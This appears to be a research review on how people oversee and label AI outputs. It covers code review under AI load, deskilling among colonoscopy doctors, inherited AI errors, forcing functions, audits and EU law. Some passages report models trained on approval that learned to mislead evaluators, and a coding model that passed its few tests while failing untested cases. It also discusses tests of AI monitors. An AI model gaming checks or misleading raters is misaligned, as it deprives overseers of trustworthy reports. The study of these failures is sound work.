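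People also review the finished code. In many companies, a developer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

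| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but each reviewer's load had doubled. The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals.

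He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were now looking closely. But reviewers still commented on AI-written code, which received about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size.

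This study shows that the company's approvals are a plausible and growing source of unverified labels, but it does not report that anyone trained a model on them either. ChatGPT is the only product discussed here whose developer has said that it used users' approvals as a reward.

### Helping raters find errors

Developers can give raters help from other models. A model can critique an answer by pointing out possible flaws, or models can debate by arguing for different answers while a person judges. The evidence on both methods is mixed, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate has helped only where the debaters know something the judge does not, such as when only they have read the text in question.

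In their own fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

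The researchers then showed raters different amounts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. When raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy rose where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the split of sentences between raters and the AI stayed the same, raters must have been right on about 85% of the difficult ones. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

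Quotations probably help because they make a rater who checks more likely to find the error, and they leave the judgement to the rater. A verdict from the AI gives the rater a reason not to check. But the AI still selects which sources to show, and if it misses the one page that contradicts a sentence, the rater may miss it too.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion about showing people a model's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, some after seeing the model's two most likely answers. Seeing them raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. The answers therefore helped people recognise when the model was right but did not clearly help them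 find its errors. Accuracy did not measurably fall on the questions the model got wrong, although the paper concludes that people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it difficult to help judges who have already seen the output of an AI that is usually right. As a remedy, it proposes training models to imitate how the best judges work. The models would also learn any bias that those judges share, which is also a problem with giving extra weight to the most capable doctors' overrides.

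The alternative is to reward outcomes that a computer can verify instead of raters' approval. For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after the original training. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. On the reading task, the training did not reward good explanations, and the model's weak ones left evaluators unsure even when its answer was right.

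An automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. The programming model that learned to mislead people had also trained on automatic tests, but only on the two simplest for each problem. It learned to pass those tests and fail on cases they didn't cover. Developers can add more tests for programs and arithmetic. But OpenAI reports that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and no automatic test can settle which of two pieces of advice is better.

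## Studies of reviewers who work with a machine over time

A person who labels a case independently may still have worked with the machine on thousands of others, and that experience may have changed their judgement. They may have lost skill through lack of practice and so make more errors when working unaided. They may also have picked up the machine's own errors, in which case comparing the machine's answers with theirs will not reveal those errors, and retraining the machine on their answers will repeat them.

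### Bainbridge's irony

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her reasoning in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: as the system does more of the work, operators' skills fade and they lose track of what is going on around the system, so they are least able to step in when it matters most.

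In the formula c = v × d, a reliable machine can lower v, the share of outputs that reviewers check. Bainbridge's argument implies that d, the share of errors they find when they check, falls too. A fall in d is harder to reverse. A hospital that discovers a fault can tell its radiologists to check every scan from the next day, but if d has fallen from 80% to 60%, they will still miss 40% of the errors until they regain their skill.

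Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, applies the same reasoning to bone marrow samples, in which pathologists count plasma cells to diagnose a blood cancer. Hospitals want AI for this work because specialists are scarce. But pathologists who leave the routine samples to the AI see fewer cells themselves, and may lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. Gitau argues this but has no data on whether it happens.

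### Polish colonoscopies without AI

The best-known data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, particularly adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

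In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Another review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, gives the second rate as 22.1%.

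If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the study covered only six months in one country. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for recorded differences, but a comparison with centres that had carried on without AI would have been more convincing.

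Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, so they may instead have changed how they search. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks may search less of the image even when the software is off.

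### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres. This measure is less well tested than the adenoma detection rate but does not need a laboratory result.

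| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards they seemed to keep part of the gain. But their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03). The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

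Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies had conflicting results because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any skill they lost may have returned. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not fall after doctors began using it for other patients. Doctors who already had high detection rates even improved faster. Three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill, but the result is still evidence against a large, lasting loss.

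The Norwegian study cannot rule out a loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the six found fewer polyps after working with the AI than before, and three found more.

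The inexperienced doctors' flat result is harder to interpret. They might have been expected to improve, since about 17 months passed on average between their colonoscopies in the first phase and those in the last. The AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have reached a plateau, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. There is no way to tell which, because the study had no group of trainees who never had AI. Another difficulty is that three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

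### Errors that continue after the machine has gone

A doctor who misses more adenomas adds errors to the data, but they may not be the machine's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people learn a machine's particular mistake and keep making it when they work without the machine.

Participants classified images of invented tissue samples for an invented disease. Each image consisted of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the correct category depended on which colour was in the majority. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were wrong for every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light, and right for all the others. People without the AI found the 40/60 images easy. In the first experiment, with 169 students, seeing the AI's recommendations roughly tripled errors on those images.

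In two further experiments, each with just under 200 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute removed the AI partway through. In one, participants misclassified 35% of the problem images with the AI and 18% after it was removed, compared with about 5% for people who never had it. In the other, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was removed. People who did that experiment in the opposite order misclassified 7% of these images alone and then 37% with the AI, so practice without the AI did not protect them.

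Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had stopped examining the images may have needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Images with equal numbers of dark and light cells help distinguish these explanations, because the AI had never given a recommendation for them and neither answer was right. In the last experiment, people who had used the AI put 74% of these images in the category that matched its error, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. This favours the second explanation, because people who were only inattentive would have no reason to prefer that category.

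In the last experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations, but noticing them was not enough to prevent errors. The errors were very unevenly spread across participants, so the average of 33% probably combines some people who adopted the AI's rule almost completely with others who ignored it.

The test without AI came immediately after the phase with it, so these experiments do not show that the errors last for days or months. The participants also knew nothing about the disease beyond one sentence of instructions, whereas a pathologist has years of training that could help them recognize a machine's mistake. Professionals may learn from a model too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing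 a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used.

Inherited errors would make independent labels less useful for correcting a model. The hospital in the earlier example has 100 reviewed labels for end-on blood vessels, 76 of them wrong. If specialists working without the AI mislabel 7% of such vessels, the hospital must add 61 of their labels for most of the labels to be right. If they mislabel 33%, it must add 153, and if they mislabel half or more, no number is enough.

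### Small biases that grow between people and models

In those experiments, the researchers invented the AI's error. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, instead started with a small human bias and studied how it passed to a model and back to people.

Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new arrays. When they trained it on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

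The model exaggerated the bias because the human labels were unreliable. Only 63% of them were correct, so the images were often little help in predicting the label, and guessing the more common label was then more accurate. Two further tests confirmed this. With otherwise correct labels and a 3% bias towards "sad", the model's bias was also 3%. With completely random labels and the same bias, the model labelled every image sad. The photo tagger that labels every female healthcare worker a nurse, because most of them are, also errs by choosing the more common label.

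A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased model. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers. People chose "sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks with the model.

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the model. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Another group worked with these human partners and did not become more biased. In two more groups, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels, so that people thought the model was a person or that a person was the model.

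| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Answer changed after a disagreement | "Sad" first answers, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Model | Person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | Model | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| People | People | 11.3% | No significant rise |

Believing that they were dealing with a machine made people far more likely to change an answer, whereas the label had little or no effect in the earlier experiments on grading, forecasting and aircraft. The model's answers also had a separate effect. They were more biased than the human partners' answers, and Glickman and Sharot think they were also more consistent, which makes a pattern easier to learn. Because none of the human partners was as biased as the model, the human comparison does not show that people would be unaffected by a strongly biased colleague.

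People can learn good judgement from a machine in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working with algorithms that were accurate, biased or noisy. Again they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Over 30 trials with the biased algorithm, which overestimated by about 25 points, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on only a small part of its bias. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, their overestimate reached 5 points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

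A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot used it to generate pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% beforehand. There was no such increase among participants who saw abstract patterns instead.

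Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, but they did not train a second model on the judgements of people the first had influenced. They measured each link once and inferred that the cycle would continue. They also call for further research on how long the bias lasts. Their participants saw only the model's answers, so they could not unlearn its error the way a radiologist who regularly receives biopsy results might.

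### Direct answers and later mistakes

The way a machine helps people may affect how much they come to depend on it. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions for a task, the answer, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

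The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. A reviewer who misses an error may have lost the skill to catch it, or may have stopped checking. To find out which, researchers have to take the machine away. The Decoder reports an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on 15 fraction problems for pay that did not depend on performance. Those with an AI solved nearly every problem until the researchers removed it for the last three. They then solved fewer than the control group and skipped almost twice as many. People don't forget fractions that quickly, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of lower persistence.

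MIT Media Lab researchers found a similar drop in people's ability to judge news. After using AI, participants were 15% worse at identifying fake news without it than they had been before, though roughly a quarter felt that they had improved. As in Spatola's work, direct answers encouraged reliance. Chatbots that asked questions slowed people down at first, but their users later performed better without AI, which suggests that the harm comes partly from not having to think through the answer.

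### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each action the agent proposes, using plans and reasoning that appear faster than anyone can read. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also practise the underlying work less, so they become worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues add that because developers commonly train models on human feedback, training could also reinforce poor oversight.

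Their claim about attention has good support. In Anthropic's study of its coding tool, testers rejected planted dangerous commands less often as a session went on, though a break might reverse that decline. The study shows that v can fall quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether months with an agent lower d.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is much weaker. The colonoscopy studies followed professionals in real work, but their results conflict, and software that draws a box around a polyp is very different from an agent that writes a program. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports, such as those of developers who feel distant from code they have to review. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure how well someone catches errors.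 None of these studies tested the same people's ability to find an agent's mistakes before and after months of using one.

Using a machine over time can also improve people's own judgment. In the dots experiment, participants' unaided estimates improved after they worked with the accurate algorithm. However, they made their own estimate every time before seeing a correct one. Someone who delegates a whole task to an agent usually doesn't attempt it themselves, so they have nothing to compare with the agent's result. Users may therefore learn less from an accurate agent than from an accurate adviser.

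## Tests of safeguards, and what the law requires

A safeguard can help reviewers catch more errors, or it can keep missed errors out of the training data. Researchers have mostly tested the first kind.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If a doctor has to record her own diagnosis before she sees the machine's, she must look at the evidence herself, and the machine's answer cannot anchor her first judgement. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, automatic response.

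*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "forcing" designs, which delayed the AI's suggestion, on 199 online workers. The workers saw photos of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. In the first design, people chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

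| What workers saw | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it over all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the correction rate, though people without the AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing, and this drop cancelled most of the gain. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point drop is a rough estimate, but it is a reason to measure how forcing affects people's decisions when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

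The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. Workers found these designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

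Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help in a medical experiment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As an extra sign of a fault, the image shown with each of the last ten sounds came from a different recording. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The others answered first and could change their answers after seeing it.

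Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of wrong recommendations that people corrected. It was 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for people who decided first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that deciding first helped. Among people who decided first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so people were abandoning right answers because of the AI's wrong advice.

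The participants may have had good reason to change their answers, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose that a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the machine is right in 86% of these disagreements. A doctor who decides first will notice the disagreement, but still needs some way to tell which answer is wrong. Only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

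The results may conflict because the AI's errors are easier to confirm in one task than in the other. Someone who notices the rice on the plate can be sure that the AI missed it, but a faint heart murmur is still uncertain on a second hearing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure in a task that is hard to check, where three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

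Deciding first can improve the training data even where it does not improve the decision. The first answer is an independent label, and a hospital gets one for every case if its software stores that answer separately. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound experiment, first answers were more accurate than final ones, so they would have made better training labels. Deciding first also means answering every case twice. Schlicker and colleagues expect diagnosis to take longer as a result, but suggest that doctors may keep their skills better. However, people who have worked with a machine for a long time may repeat its mistakes even in their first answers, as the experiments on inherited errors showed.

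### Explanations

Developers often add explanations, hoping reviewers will notice bad reasoning. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the output took less effort than solving the task alone. Other studies it cites found that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

The meal experiment shows why. For each suggested swap, the explanation gave the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. When the AI had overlooked the rice, these figures were about the wrong ingredient. People could notice the error only by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photo and seeing that rice was missing. An explanation that points to evidence, such as the contract clause that supports an answer, gives the reviewer something to check quickly. The fact-checkers described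 earlier likewise did better with quotations from sources than with the AI's verdict.

### Planted errors

A manager can slip known errors into the decisions a reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures the correction rate directly and may also keep reviewers alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on alertness without any AI. Students looked for rare letters among similar ones, such as a T among Ls. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target, and in most versions they showed students afterwards where the target was. Detection of the ordinary rare targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

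When students had to look for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often, but examined no more letters than before. A hospital can plant only the errors it has thought of, and if it plants only blood vessels marked as tumours, it may therefore get better at catching that error but no better at finding tumours the machine missed.

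Airports have used the method for years. Software projects stored images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

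*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do much of the work. The company would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and count how many get past both its AI monitors and its staff. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the staff behind those monitors. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands used hired testers rather than such staff.

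A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 planted errors has a correction rate of 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The rate for the machine's own errors may be lower if the planted ones are easier to spot, or if reviewers check more carefully because they know they are being tested. The hospital must remove every planted error before it can affect a patient or enter the training data.

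### Time to check and practice without the machine

A workload limit can raise v, the share of outputs that reviewers check. Suppose a radiologist has 400 minutes for 100 scans and a proper check takes eight minutes. She can check half of them, so if she finds 80% of the errors in those, her correction rate cannot exceed 40%. With a limit of 50 scans, the rate could reach 80%.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. A countdown made the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* rely more on the model, and software reviewers with twice as much code to read left comments on a smaller share of it, but neither study tested whether a limit helped people catch more errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that a surge of flags from even an accurate AI monitor could overload reviewers and greatly lengthen the time between an agent's harmful action and a human response.

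Regular practice without the machine is meant to maintain d, the share of errors that reviewers find when they check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays for such practice and sometimes loses its automated checker. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from keeping people skilled. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped routine practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The model's decision-makers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so telling them about the risk would not change their choice.

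A rule requiring the organisation to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15% with the best checker and would not raise them with the two weaker ones. These figures come from a model, not a real organisation. Gan and Gan note that some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

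If radiologists practised on a random selection of current scans with the AI switched off, the hospital would also get independent labels it could use for an audit.

### An audit of 500 cases

In an audit, a hospital draws 500 cases at random from everything the machine processed, including cases that no one questioned. Specialists label them without seeing the machine's output or the original report. Suppose that the machine was wrong in 40 of them. Its estimated error rate is 8%, and the 95% margin of error is

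1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5.6% and 10.4%. To halve the margin, the hospital would need 2,000 cases.

The same audit shows how well the original reviewers did. Suppose they had corrected 10 of the 40 errors and changed none of the correct outputs. Their correction rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because there were only 40 errors. The machine alone was right in 92% of cases, and the reviewers raised that to 94%. If the hospital had checked the machine only against the reviewers' final answers, it would have found ten disagreements and put the machine's error rate at 2% rather than 8%.

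Random audits can miss rare errors. If a type of error does not appear in the 500 audited cases, it could still affect up to about 0.6% of all cases, or 600 a year in a hospital that reads 100,000 scans annually. The specialists also make mistakes. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the machine, they will disagree with it in about 12% of cases, instead of the 8% expected if they made no mistakes. A second specialist can settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer was the machine's, but this will not reveal errors that the machine and the first specialist share.

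The legal scholar Price recommends random-sample audits of medical AI already in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He also wants developers to test their systems before approval with as little help from clinicians as possible, to show how well the systems perform alone. In an interview with Michigan Law, he called for monitoring the human and the AI together over time. Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up dedicated units for this kind of work, staffed by clinicians, statisticians and IT specialists.

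### Which labels to train on

A hospital can also choose which of its labels to use for retraining. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who corrects 24% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of right outputs, checks 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which the machine gets 100 wrong. Suppose also that specialists independently label 100 random cases and get 5% wrong.

| Labels used for training | Number | Wrong labels | Bias that remains |
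|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed labels | 1,000 | 103 (10.3%) | The machine's uncorrected errors and the reviewer's wrong overrides |
| Acceptances only | 949 | 76 (8.0%) | Every label repeats the machine's answer |
| Overrides only | 51 | 27 (53%) | Every label contradicts the machine's answer |
| Independent labels only | 100 | 5 (5%) | The specialists' own errors, and few examples of rare cases |

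Acceptances contain a smaller share of wrong labels than the full set, but they cannot correct the model and mostly make it more confident in what it already does. Overrides do contain corrections, but even if every override were correct, a model trained on them alone would learn to reverse its old answers, 90% of which were right. Overrides also cover only the errors that reviewers notice.

Independent labels avoid these biases, but the 100 cases include only about ten of the machine's errors. The hospital can label more cases of a kind it suspects the machine gets wrong, such as end-on blood vessels, if it leaves them out of its estimate of the overall error rate. Reviewed labels are better when review is good. A reviewer who corrected 90% of errors and never overrode a right output would leave only ten mistakes in 1,000 labels, though those ten might all be of the same kind.

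A hospital can choose between these policies only if its database records which version of the model produced each output, whether the reviewer saw that output before answering, and what the reviewer changed. These records do not correct errors by themselves, but engineers need them to discard suspect cases, as in the simulations.

Expert time is limited, so many systems send people only the cases where the model's output is uncertain. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes active learning, in which an algorithm picks uncertain or especially informative cases for experts to label. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI system that sends uncertain inputs to manual review, and says users should also be able to pass any other case to a radiologist and record the reason.

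Suppose that 60 of the machine's 100 errors are among its 200 least certain outputs. Experts who check those 200 can find 60 errors, while a random 200 would contain about 20. But the other 40 errors stay in the training data, as the confident errors did in the simulations with a higher threshold. A hospital could therefore use most of its checks on uncertain cases and reserve a fixed share for cases chosen at random.

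How much this saves depends on how well the model's uncertainty identifies its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, lending and welfare. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

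Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much on its own. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even in experts. They also note that the Act does not specify how staff should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they can manage when an automated component fails. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards to explain the AI's outputs and fixed procedures for overriding them. Given the test results on explanations, a hospital that follows this advice should measure whether its staff catch more errors.

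Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. This clearly covers a model that updates itself in use. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stays fixed for a year while its developers collect reviewed labels for the next version, although the model's errors could enter that version in the same way.

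Neither article applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

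Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

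As with the Polish job centres, a high acceptance rate alone does not show whether the review is meaningful. An independent audit of the correction rate would be better evidence, along with records of the information reviewers consulted and the time they had.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend, as a safeguard, that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

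Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. People cannot reliably perform the checks the policies require, yet an agency can point to its reviewers to justify an otherwise unacceptable algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the employee who approved the output takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the system goes into use.

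One reply is that reviewers do catch errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose risk scores were wrongly low, and participants in the heart-sound experiment corrected 58% of the errors made by an AI that was always wrong. Without reviewers, those errors would have taken effect. This is a good reason to keep reviewers once a flawed system is in use, but it doesn't answer Green's question of whether the agency should use it.

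Whether review helps depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In their first block, participants with the AI were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 90%, so review made the results worse. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, participants with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than participants without it. A hospital may not know which situation it is in, since most participants did not notice the change.

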